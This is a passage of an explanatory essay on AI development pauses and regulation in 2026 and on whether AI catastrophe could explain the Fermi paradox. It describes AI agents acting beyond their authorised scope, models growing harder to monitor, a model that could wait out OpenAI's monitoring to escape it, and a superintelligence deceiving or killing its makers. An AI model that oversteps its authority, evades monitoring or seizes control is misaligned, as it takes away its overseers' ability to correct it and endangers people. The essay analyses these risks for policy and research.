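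**Genetic engineering** had a pause that looks more like recent events in AI. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the following year, and the work resumed. The community was small, most of its members could accept a delay, and the dangers proved less serious than they had feared. This precedent doesn't help much if AI safety research takes decades.

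Biologists have shown more lasting restraint over **editing the genes of human embryos** to make children. The practice is technically possible but widely condemned, and it offers no military advantage. Even so, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had done it, and a court later sent him to prison. A norm that one person breaks in secret may still succeed if the harm is limited to a few people.

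The most complete success is probably the 1987 agreement to phase out **chemicals that destroy the ozone layer**. Relatively few companies made them, scientists could measure the damage, and manufacturers found substitutes. The nearest equivalent to those substitutes in AI would be specialised systems that provided most of the benefits of superintelligence without its dangers. They might reduce the temptation to build superintelligence, but a government that wanted a decisive advantage over its rivals might not accept them.

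In these cases, restraint lasted longest where the technology offered little advantage or where people could get the same benefits another way. Superintelligence would offer an enormous advantage to anyone who controlled it, but nobody would control an unsafe one. If governments came to believe this, they would have a stronger selfish reason to stop than they had with nuclear weapons.

### Earth in late 2026

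By early December 2026 nobody had built a superintelligence, but several companies were openly working towards one. These companies and their governments show signs of both racing and restraint.

In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the race model, in which a leader with a rival just behind takes hardly any precautions. In June, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI. A day earlier OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, should set the rules.

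Both companies did later slow down on their own. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models twice within three months, after AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said the September pause had a "real competitive cost". It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. But training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, as The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported. By December OpenAI was widening access to other models in the same family, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

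Amodei had called for a slower pace in a September essay. At the end of November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted better security and alignment and was not responding to any incident. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

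If those figures are right, the delay used up between about a ninth and a quarter of the American lead over China. Even if the American companies acted together and gave up their whole lead, they would gain a year at most. If making superintelligence safe takes much longer than that, a delay cannot be enough unless China joins in.

The extent of this restraint is disputed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training begins, and that the company released new products in September and November as usual. The blog accepts that something was probably delayed, because Anthropic had mentioned the delay in the October prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to its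 competitors, and Anthropic now has shareholders who may object to this.

Not every company slowed down. Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Amodei's proposals, notes that Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November.

### A speed limit

Amodei rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Thezvi points out that the worry about authoritarian states applies only if those states don't pause too, and asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included everyone. Thezvi also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks safe development is possible, or of how Anthropic would discover in time that it isn't.

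Amodei wants a legal limit rather than a pause. The limit would apply to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Safety work would be exempt.

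The wait matters most if AI can do nearly all of the research. If each model could then design and train its successor in 30 days, there could be twelve generations a year without a wait. A 14-day wait would reduce this to about eight, and a wait of 60 to 90 days to three or four. People would have more time to study each model before it helped to build the next. The wait would slow an accelerating process but not stop it, and companies could still use older models for research during the wait. It would also be hard to enforce, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

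OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. It suggests limits on how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may become. These could be relaxed as safety methods and human abilities improve. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's reason, which is that even a perfectly aligned system that is "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is an unusual position for a company, since it would limit its own product. But UA.News notes that OpenAI does not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

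### Governments

In September, Amodei, other company leaders and politicians had already taken some steps towards common rules. An accord between the White House and leading AI companies encouraged measures similar to Anthropic's plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The accord is not legally binding, so it depends on each company still thinking cooperation is worthwhile.

Congress has several stronger proposals before it. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) describes one that would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. Another, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the act covers only systems offered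 to others and incidents outside structured testing. That leaves a serious gap, because a first superintelligence could become dangerous inside its developer's laboratory, before it was offered to anyone.

Neither proposal had become law by the start of December, but the politics may be changing. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

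Relations between the United States and China show a similar mixture. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments agreed in September to hold what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims, which include preventing misunderstandings, sharing methods for testing advanced models and warning each other of serious incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury Secretary said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

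EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at the same summit, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The American chip rule of 16 November took effect on the day they met. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control and that Beijing opposed the rule.

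None of the announced aims limits what either country may build, but they could make such a limit easier to agree on later. Sharing test results may lead the two governments to similar views of the danger, and warning each other of incidents may give each less reason to suspect the other of hiding something.

### Is safety research keeping pace?

Restraint will save a civilisation only if it makes good use of the time gained. There are some signs that Anthropic is doing so. UA.News reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and related work, that more than 100 other employees are following, and that it has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. These figures measure effort, not how much closer anyone is to making a superintelligence safe, and most of the vulnerabilities presumably have more to do with preventing break-ins than with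 a machine's goals.

OpenAI's Control Room, also described by The Insider, is a more concrete advance. It can stop any of the company's models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Before a model produces an answer, its software must get approval from the system, and if the system fails, all requests are blocked until it works again. Another AI model monitors frontier models during training and can trigger a stop. These measures make an ordinary failure easier to contain, but they would be much less reliable against a model that understood the monitoring and waited until it could escape it.

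Some evidence points the other way. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Thezvi adds that outside evaluators do not have the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. If monitoring gets harder with each generation of models, safety research has to improve just to keep the risk from rising.

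Surveys give a rough idea of how experts see the overall risk. In late 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5 per cent, rising to 10 per cent when the question specifically mentioned a failure to control advanced AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of prediction, put it at 0.38 per cent.

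These estimates are far below 99 per cent, but they don't directly contradict the threshold claim, which assumes that a civilisation takes no unusual measures. The respondents could assume that humanity would take some, or would not build superintelligence in the period they had in mind. They also answered before the events of 2026. Nobody has a record of predicting extinctions correctly, so the wide disagreement between the groups is probably more informative than either median.

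### What one unfinished case can show

Earth shows that a civilisation can slow down. Companies here have delayed profitable work for the sake of safety when no law forced them to. But one example doesn't show that restraint is common. If we start by treating every possible share of civilisations that slow down as equally likely, and then observe one that does, the true share could still plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 99 per cent. Even that range assumes that Earth is a random example, which we can't check.

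Earth's case would be more informative if we knew its outcome. If 99 per cent of civilisations build an unsafe superintelligence by default, Earth has a one in a hundred chance of building a safe one by default, compared with one in two if only half of civilisations do. A safe superintelligence on Earth would therefore favour the less pessimistic view by a factor of 50, provided humanity had achieved it without unusual measures. If humanity escaped because a world government with extraordinary powers prevented every unsafe project, the threshold claim could still be true.

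The pauses of 2026 are only weak evidence that we will avoid unsafe superintelligence, because developers racing to build it may still stop for a few weeks to fix a problem. Suppose that 80 per cent of the civilisations that eventually fail make pauses like these, and that 95 per cent of those that succeed do. Observing the pauses would then raise the odds of success by a factor of only about 1.2. An agreement that held for decades while safety research caught up would be far stronger evidence, since few of the civilisations that fail would ever have managed one.

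## Could AI catastrophes account for the silent sky?

The filter claim is about what happened on other planets over the past ten billion years, and even a safe outcome on Earth would be little evidence about that. The best-known attempt to quantify the claim is *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter* (Garrett, 2024).

### One or two civilisations at a time

Garrett assumes that other technical civilisations arise in the Milky Way, and that they develop AI and then superintelligence early on. He describes two ways AI could destroy them. Before superintelligence, rival groups use AI as a weapon, and its fast decisions could escalate a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both living beings and machines. Later, a superintelligence might wipe out its makers, perhaps with an engineered virus.

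Garrett thinks a civilisation spread over several planets would be much safer from both. But AI depends mostly on computation and can help to improve itself, while space travel is limited by energy, materials and what bodies can endure. He expects superintelligence to be possible within a few decades, whereas a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or centuries. If superintelligence comes first everywhere, almost all civilisations collapse while they still live on one planet. He estimates that they communicate by radio for only 100 to 200 years.

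He puts this lifetime into the Drake equation, with his 0.1 a year for the astronomical factors and the astronomers' usual 0.1 for the biological and social ones:

N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 L

So a new civilisation appears about once a century and lasts for one or two centuries, which means the galaxy contains one or two at a time. Garrett adds that today's large radio telescopes cover only a small patch of sky at once. Since radio leakage like ours is also hard to detect, it is no surprise that nobody has heard anything.

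Only the first of these inputs rests on measurements. Garrett takes it from *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox* (Prantzos, 2020). The Milky Way has formed about eight stars a year on average. Roughly a tenth of them have a suitable mass, and surveys suggest that about 20 per cent of Sun-like stars have a planet of roughly Earth's size in an Earth-like orbit. Multiplying these figures gives 0.16 such planets a year, and Prantzos adopts a value of about 0.1. He considers the estimate rather optimistic, although including small red stars could raise it by a factor of 10 to 20. A planet of the right size in the right orbit may still have no air or water.

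The second 0.1 is the fraction of such planets that produce a technological civilisation. Prantzos points out that no data put a lower limit on this fraction, and Garrett himself calls the value highly optimistic.

The typical lifetime of a civilisation is also an assumption. In an article for The Conversation, Garrett puts it at less than 100 years, counting from 1960, when humans became able to send and receive interstellar signals, to 2040, his estimated date for superintelligence. He is therefore generalising to the whole galaxy from one civilisation, using an end date that is a forecast.

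The lack of radio signals does little to test that figure. If civilisations lasted 10,000 years, the same equation would give 100 of them at any one time. They would typically be about 8,000 light years apart by Prantzos's formula (about 80,000 light years divided by the square root of N). We couldn't detect leakage like our own from that distance either.

Garrett (2025) later interpreted the same numbers differently in *Blink and you'll miss it*, replacing the lifetime L with the period during which our instruments could detect a civilisation. He supposes that a technology improves about a millionfold between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete. That takes 20 doublings, so if technology doubles every five years, the period lasts about 100 years. N is again about 1, but in this version civilisations may survive for millions of years after our instruments can no longer detect them. We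 therefore can't infer from a short detectable period whether a civilisation died at the end of it.

### A hundred million predecessors

A short lifetime can explain why few civilisations are transmitting at the same time, but not why we find nothing left by earlier ones. That depends on how many civilisations have ever existed. *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species* (2015) rewrites the Drake equation to count every technological species that has ever evolved, leaving out the lifetime term, L.

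Garrett's inputs are enough for this calculation, though he does not make it himself. At a rate of 0.01 a year, about 100 million civilisations would have arisen over ten billion years. On his assumptions the total might be half that, because a planet probably needs billions of years to produce a civilisation. Civilisations from the last ten million years might not have had time to reach us, but they make up only about a thousandth of the total.

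If each civilisation passes with the same small probability, the expected number of expanding civilisations is 100 million times that probability. To expect fewer than one, the pass probability has to be below one in 100 million. The following figures assume that civilisations pass or fail independently:

| Share of civilisations ruined | Expected number that expand | Chance that none expands |
|---|---|---|
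| 99% | 1,000,000 | practically 0 |
| 99.9999% | 100 | practically 0 |
| 99.999999% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9999999% | 0.1 | 90% |

If a disaster ruined 99 per cent of 100 million civilisations, a million would still survive, so it would have to ruin an even larger share to explain the silent sky. Alexander (2014), in *Don’t fear the Filter*, accepts that unfriendly AI might in theory do this, but finds it hard to believe that almost every advanced civilisation would fall to it.

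A few long-lived exceptions would also change the radio calculation, because the L in the Drake equation is an average lifetime. *Relative Likelihood of Success* (2018) gives an example in which one per cent of technological species last about 100 million years. Even if all the others perish immediately, the average is then a million years, and Garrett's equation would give 10,000 civilisations in the galaxy today instead of one or two. If ordinary civilisations last 100 years, the average stays below 200 years only if no more than about one in a million lasts 100 million years.

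The requirement is stricter still if we could see expanding civilisations in other galaxies. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes a limiting case in which each suitable planet has a chance of about 2.5 × 10<sup>−24</sup> of producing a technological species. At that value, such a species would evolve only once in 100 runs of the observable universe's history, which implies about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> suitable planets. If one in ten produced a civilisation, as Garrett assumes for the Milky Way, there would have been about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> civilisations. Fewer could have become visible by now, because we see distant galaxies as they were long ago, but the number would still be far greater than 100 million.

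Garrett does mention that astronomers have found no civilisations spanning whole galaxies, and he takes this as further support for a filter that stops civilisations within a few centuries. It is evidence for a filter of some kind, but his paper gives no reason to think that fewer than one civilisation in 100 million gets past AI. He has since acknowledged part of this difficulty, writing in 2025 that long-lived relics are possible, "although we might expect to have already detected them". *SETI's blind spot* (Garrett 2026) lists automatic beacons and very large structures among things that might outlast their builders.

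All of this depends on the optimistic estimate of the second factor. If only one suitable planet in a million produced a civilisation, the Milky Way would have had about 1,000 of them, and a pass probability of one in 1,000 would be low enough to account for the silent sky.

### A coin for each civilisation, or one law for all

Few people who worry about AI put the risk anywhere near 99.999999 per cent. A 50 per cent estimate of ruin would predict 50 million expanding civilisations if it meant that half of all civilisations fail. But it may instead express uncertainty about a law that holds for every civilisation, namely whether anyone able to build a superintelligence can learn to make it safe in time. If nobody can, every civilisation that builds one fails for the same reason.

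If you have a coin with either two heads or two tails and don't know which, you should give heads a 50 per cent chance on the first toss. But you should also expect 100 million tosses to come out the same way, which would practically never happen with a fair coin.

*Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (Verendel and Häggström, 2015) treats the pass probability as a single unknown number that applies to every civilisation, and revises the estimate of it to account for the silence. This allows an intermediate case, in which every civilisation has the same chance but that chance could equally well be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. In all the cases below, humanity starts with a 50 per cent chance of passing. The figures assume that 100 million other civilisations reached our stage and that we would have seen any that passed.

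| What the 50 per cent means | Chance of a silent sky | Humanity's chance of passing, given the silence |
|---|---|---|
| Each civilisation tosses its own fair coin | 1 in 10<sup>30,000,000</sup> | 50% |
| All have the same chance, which could be anything from 0 to 100% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Either all fail or all pass, with even odds | 50% | practically 0 |

A law that gives every civilisation the same outcome can explain the silence, whereas a separate coin toss for each one can't. But anyone who accepts this explanation can't still give humanity a 50 per cent chance of survival. If 100 million civilisations came before us and the law let them survive, we would see them. Since we don't, the law must be fatal, unless that many civilisations never existed.

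The result also depends on the probabilities assumed before considering the silent sky. Verendel and Häggström also try treating every power of ten down to 10<sup>−100</sup> as equally likely for the pass probability. This puts 92 per cent of the weight on values below one in 100 million, so a silent sky would be no surprise. But it also gives humanity an average chance of passing of only about 0.4 per cent, even before accounting for the silence. They warn that all such conclusions are highly tentative.

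To explain the silent sky, a shared law must also leave almost no room for luck or good government. Suppose only a united and exceptionally patient civilisation can make superintelligence safe, and one civilisation in 10,000 fits this description. Then 10,000 out of every 100 million civilisations would still get through. The law must also stop civilisations that never build a superintelligence, because one that banned it could still send out settlers or simpler machines.

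The technical reasons for ruin may hold on every planet, so they are better candidates for such a law than races, secrecy or weak regulation. It would be remarkable if those social problems were severe enough to be fatal in all 100 million civilisations.

### The second species and the dark forest

Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, gives a reason for AI catastrophe that might apply to every civilisation. He uses what others have called the second species argument, that an advanced AI would in effect be another intelligent species on the same planet. The last time two intelligent species shared the Earth, modern humans interbred with the Neanderthals, killed them and possibly ate them, and only modern humans are left. Bailey suspects that a planet may have room for only one "most intelligent species". He also relies on the point that most goals give a machine a reason to gather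 resources.

Bailey arrives at AI partly by elimination. He thinks a Great Filter has to strike too fast for an intelligent species to respond, which makes climate change an unlikely candidate. Nuclear weapons are hard to make, and humanity has survived them so far, whereas AI is spreading quickly and people don't fully understand it. But a filter doesn't have to be fast, because a slow decline that nobody could reverse would also silence a civilisation. Speed isn't enough either, because a fast disaster that spared one civilisation in a thousand would still leave far too many for the sky to be silent.

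The comparison with Neanderthals is also a single case, and it does not explain a silent sky well. After the Neanderthals disappeared, modern humans settled almost every part of the planet. If machines replace their makers in the same way, an intelligent and ambitious species will still be there. Bailey recognises this, and suggests that the filter might be the AI of whichever civilisation built one first, now travelling through space and destroying any living rivals that reveal themselves. This differs from the usual filter claim, because most civilisations would be destroyed by another civilisation's AI and need never have built their own. Bailey says there is currently no astrobiological evidence that AI is the filter.

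The economist Wim Naudé argues in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that any advanced civilisation we met would probably be a machine intelligence, and that it would be dangerous even if we had made our own AI safe. One of his arguments uses a simple game in which Earth can broadcast a signal or stay silent. If Earth broadcasts, a more advanced neighbour can reply, keep quiet or attack. An attack destroys Earth and benefits the neighbour by removing a possible future threat, while every other outcome is worth zero to both sides. The neighbour's best choice is to attack, so Earth's best choice is to stay silent. If every civilisation reasons this way, the galaxy may be full of civilisations in hiding. This is the dark forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin.

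This result follows from the assumed payoffs. In the game, the neighbour loses nothing by attacking, although Naudé notes elsewhere that an attack might reveal the attacker's position. If the expected harm from being discovered outweighed the benefit of removing Earth, the neighbour would do better to leave it alone. The hypothesis also requires every civilisation to start hiding early enough, including those that have not thought of the danger.

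Naudé also argues that civilisations have strong reasons to expand. A single planet's resources are limited, natural selection may favour civilisations that spread, and a civilisation that stays at home leaves its surroundings to possible enemies. To reconcile this with the silent sky, he considers that colonisation may be patchy, that we may be early, or that there is a Great Filter. He suggests that superintelligence may be a technology that every civilisation eventually discovers and none survives. But if superintelligences have such strong reasons to colonise the galaxy, it is hard to see how they could be the reason nobody has.

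These papers also give different practical advice. Garrett wants strict regulation of AI, and Bailey suggests considering a worldwide moratorium on some AI research. Naudé wants to speed up AI development so that Earth can defend itself against alien machines. That would make sense only if alien machines were a greater danger to us than our own, and if AI is the filter, speeding up its development would be one of the worst things a civilisation could do.

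### Other planets as a refuge

Garrett's timetable matters because he thinks settling other planets would protect a civilisation. If one settlement fell to its own AI, the others might survive and learn from the mistake. A civilisation could also test advanced AI at remote outposts without endangering everyone.

Settling more planets protects a civilisation from AI disasters only if each disaster stays on one planet. Suppose that ten settlements each build a superintelligence, each with an independent 10 per cent risk of disaster. If every disaster stays on one planet, the chance of losing all ten settlements is one in ten billion. But if a single hostile superintelligence can reach and destroy the other settlements, each additional builder increases the danger to all of them. The chance of losing everything is then about 65 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a civilisation that built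 only one superintelligence on one planet.

Distance would be a weak defence against a superintelligence. A radio message from Earth reaches Mars in 3 to 22 minutes, so a machine could quickly try to deceive the settlers or take over their computers. It could also travel there. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) argues that if humans can work out how to reach a space colony, superintelligent machines will get there first, partly because they can withstand greater acceleration. Garrett also acknowledges that the settlements he proposes as a refuge might not be ready before the danger arrives, because AI would probably be a key tool for building them.

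Settlement would be more useful against lesser disasters. An engineered virus released on Earth, or a nuclear war started there by fast but limited software, might not reach Mars. In his article for The Conversation, Garrett describes a war between military AI systems that destroys both the civilisation and the machines. A self-sustaining settlement could survive such a war if neither side attacked it.

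But if settlement does protect civilisations, the filter claim holds only if almost none of them settle other planets before superintelligence arrives. Suppose that superintelligence typically arrives 80 years after radio, and self-sustaining settlement 300 years after it. Suppose also that these times vary independently from planet to planet, following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two thirds of civilisations within a factor of two of each typical time. Settlement would then come first for about one civilisation in eleven, or nine million out of 100 million. Some might settle early because they have a second habitable planet nearby, or because weaker gravity at home makes spaceflight easier. If settlement does not protect anyone, neither these differences nor Garrett's comparison between the pace of AI and the pace of settlement matters.

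The catastrophe would also have to come before self-replicating probes, which might be possible long before settlers could live on another planet. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* points out that a later filter can't explain the silence, because the probes could carry on. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* calculates that a ten-kilogram probe travelling at one per cent of the speed of light would have about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a large power station produces in about half a day. Launching and slowing the probe would take more energy, and a probe that could copy itself from local materials might have to be much heavier. Even so, energy alone would probably not stop an industrial civilisation from sending one.

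Garrett remarks that a machine civilisation would be especially well adapted to space and might spread throughout the galaxy, which creates a problem for his explanation. A war fought with limited AI could destroy the machines along with their makers, but it requires no superintelligence. A superintelligence that had killed its makers would no longer need them, and Garrett doesn't explain what would then destroy it. Centauri Dreams objects that our searches should detect the activities of such machines too.

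## Would a machine that replaced its makers be visible?

The main objection to the filter claim is that a superintelligence that had killed its makers would probably spread through space, and would then be as visible as the civilisation it replaced. People who took the danger from AI seriously raised this objection in 2010, before most of the papers that defend the claim and fourteen years before Garrett's paper.

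### An objection from people who took AI risk seriously

Anything that spreads visibly through space has passed the Great Filter, whether or not it is alive or friendly. So if an AI escapes human control and rearranges the reachable universe, our star will have passed the entire filter, as Grace pointed out in *SIA says AI is no big threat* (2010). We would also be the first in our part of the universe to get this far, because an earlier machine would already have rearranged it. Grace concluded that the silent sky makes such an outcome less likely. The silence is evidence for large filters both behind us and ahead of us, but there would be no large filter ahead if an AI were going to take over the universe. Peaceful expansion becomes less likely for the same reason.

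Hanson accepted the point in *Beware future filters* (2010) and used it to shorten his list of possible future disasters. He expected many readers to suggest unfriendly AI, as unsafe superintelligence was then usually called. But if that were the filter, he wrote, "we'd see the paperclips out there", referring to an imaginary machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. He also removed descendants whose values differ from ours, and fast-spreading "grey goo" (tiny machines that copy themselves out of whatever they touch). That left slower grey goo, engineered pandemics, sudden extreme climate change, nuclear war, a totalitarian government that ends growth, and hostile aliens. Hanson thought all of these unlikely, and doubted that they would destroy all advanced life on Earth. He still thought nearly all of the filter was most likely in our past, perhaps at the origin of life.

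Hanson later repeated in parentheses that the disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". This prompted Gregory Lewis to write *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (2012), which argues that two common beliefs conflict. If the filter is ahead of us, many civilisations have reached our stage, and if unfriendly AI usually replaces them, their machines should be everywhere. So the more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead, the less they should expect it to be AI, and anyone who is sure that AI is the main danger should think that few civilisations get this far. Lewis allowed that AI could still be dangerous, since intelligent life might arise on one planet in 10<sup>100</sup> and then have only a one in ten chance of surviving its own machines.

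Yudkowsky replied under the post that unfriendly AI "exacerbates, and certainly does not explain," the Great Filter, and that as far as he knew his colleagues had always thought so. Another commenter could not find any writer who had seriously argued that AI explained the silence, although someone else pointed out that Wikipedia listed "a badly programmed super-intelligence" among the possible causes. Academic papers arguing that it does came later.

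*The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* (Armstrong, 2014) makes the objection in four sentences. Once a civilisation has AI, the AI could easily colonise the universe, so the filter must come before anyone can build AI. If AI is easy, we may be about to build it, which leaves hardly any time for a filter between now and then. So either the filter is behind us or AI is hard. One commenter suggested that civilisations might perish just as they are about to build AI. Another replied that this would require some destructive technology to come immediately before superintelligence on every planet, but civilisations probably make discoveries in different orders.

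Armstrong wrote that AI *could* colonise the universe. Most attempts to rescue the filter claim depend on the possibility that it would not.

### How much should the silence change our minds?

A small calculation shows how the objection changes someone's beliefs. Suppose civilisations at our stage are equally likely to be common or rare, and one general law decides what becomes of them all. There is a 10 per cent chance that they all end in silent ruin, a 45 per cent chance that they all build an unsafe AI that expands, and a 45 per cent chance that they all expand safely. These chances are the same whether civilisations are common or rare. Finally, suppose the sky could not look empty if civilisations were common and either they or their AI expanded.

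An empty sky then rules out two combinations, common civilisations with unsafe expansion and common civilisations with safe expansion. Each had a probability of 0.5 × 0.45, or 22.5 per cent. The remaining possibilities add up to 55 per cent:

- common civilisations and silent ruin, 5 per cent
- rare civilisations and silent ruin, 5 per cent
- rare civilisations and unsafe expansion, 22.5 per cent
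- rare civilisations and safe expansion, 22.5 per cent

Dividing each by 0.55 gives the new probabilities. Silent ruin rises from 10 to 18 per cent, and each kind of expansion falls from 45 to 41 per cent. The chance that civilisations are common changes most, falling from 50 to 9 per cent.

Lewis thought that the silence should lower AI's share of the total risk to humanity, and in this example it does, from 82 per cent (45 of the 55 points) to 69 per cent. But the risk from AI itself hardly changes. Its share falls mostly because the other risk increases.

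The result depends heavily on how common we thought civilisations were. If q is the initial probability that they are common and r is the initial probability of silent ruin, the probability of silent ruin after seeing an empty sky is

r / (r + (1 − r)(1 − q))

With r at 10 per cent, the figures are:

| Initial chance that civilisations are common | Silent ruin | Unsafe expansion | Safe expansion |
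|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 41% | 41% |
| 90% | 53% | 24% | 24% |
| 99% | 92% | 4% | 4% |

The silence of the sky should reassure people about expanding AI only if they were already very confident that civilisations are common. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* takes roughly the reassured view. It argues that unless we are unique, something limits civilisations like ours before they grow much further, and that this limit differs from the usual story of machines with unlimited demand for resources. The argument depends mostly on the condition "unless we are unique", because if civilisations are rare enough, the sky would be silent even if every one of them built such a machine.

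Unsafe and safe expansion remain equally likely in every row of the table because either would be visible across the sky. An empty sky could be evidence for one over the other only if one were easier to see. For example, safe expanders might take such care to leave stars and planets alone that we would miss them half the time. If we also gave even odds to civilisations being common, the probabilities after seeing an empty sky would be 51 per cent for safe expansion, 34 per cent for unsafe expansion and 15 per cent for silent ruin.

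Anyone who argues that AI explains the silence must therefore show that AI causes silent ruin. If AI accounted for a fifth of the silent ruin in the original example, the probability of a silent AI catastrophe would rise from 2 per cent to 3.6 per cent.

### What telescopes have ruled out

A machine cannot use energy without giving off heat. If it surrounded a star with solar collectors, about as far out as Earth is from the Sun, the collectors would block much of the star's visible light, warm up and glow in the infrared, mostly at wavelengths around ten micrometres. They would glow whatever the machine used the energy for, so astronomers can look for the infrared light without guessing the machine's goals.

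The best-known search is G-HAT (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies), which used data from NASA's infrared satellite WISE. In 2015 its astronomers reported that, among about 100,000 galaxies, they had found none in which a civilisation could be turning more than 85 per cent of the starlight into mid-infrared waste heat.

Garrett's figures imply 100 million past civilisations in the Milky Way, so 100,000 similar galaxies would have had ten trillion between them. If even one of those civilisations had produced a machine that went on to capture nearly all the light of its galaxy, early enough for the heat to reach us, the survey should have found it. If the galaxies were a fair sample, astronomers can also say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one galaxy in 33,000 has been taken over so thoroughly.

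But a machine that used a tenth of its galaxy's starlight would fall far below the 85 per cent threshold. Lowering the threshold is difficult because dust around young stars also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared, and the survey found about 50 galaxies with unusually strong infrared emission. Natural infrared sources also complicate searches of single stars. In 2024 the Hephaistos project announced seven candidates among about five million stars in our part of the Milky Way, but radio observations soon suggested that the extra infrared near three of them came from distant background galaxies.

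The Solar System gives a more sensitive test. If a machine that gathered all the energy and matter it could had arisen in the Milky Way tens of millions of years ago, it would have had time to reach us. But nothing appears to be capturing most of the Sun's light, and the asteroids look unmined. Observers could not exist in a system that such a machine had already consumed, which weakens this evidence. That does not explain why other galaxies look natural, unless the machines travel at nearly the speed of light and would arrive soon after their light did.

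So there is strong evidence against machines that use all the resources they can reach, but only weak evidence against machines that use few. AI can be a late filter only if, in practically every case, the machines use few resources or no longer exist.

### If nothing can cross between the stars

Some commenters on Armstrong's post rejected the assumption that an AI could colonise anything. One thought it vanishingly unlikely that any self-replicating thing, biological or mechanical, could survive the journey between stars. A commenter on Lewis's post made an economic argument that a technological society depends on long chains of mining, manufacturing, recycling and expertise. If the smallest self-sustaining set of these is too large to fit into a starship, the commenter argued, civilisations can expand only as far as they can be sent spare parts.

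A physical limit of this kind would apply to every civilisation, unlike most proposed explanations. But it doesn't support the filter claim, because it would explain why the galaxy has no colonists whether or not AI killed the civilisations that stayed at home.

### Disasters that destroy the machines too

In Garrett's scenario, a war between AI-controlled armies would destroy both the machines and their makers. A limited AI system might have the same result without a war. It could, for instance, design and release a lethal virus, then stop working a few weeks later when the power stations failed.

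Both disasters have to happen after machines become able to destroy a civilisation but before they can run mines, power stations and chip factories without help. After that, a machine that kills its makers can keep running. A cunning machine with long-term plans would have good reason to wait until then, since it would otherwise be destroying the people who maintain it. Disasters in this period would therefore come mainly from war, accident or machines that could not plan so far ahead.

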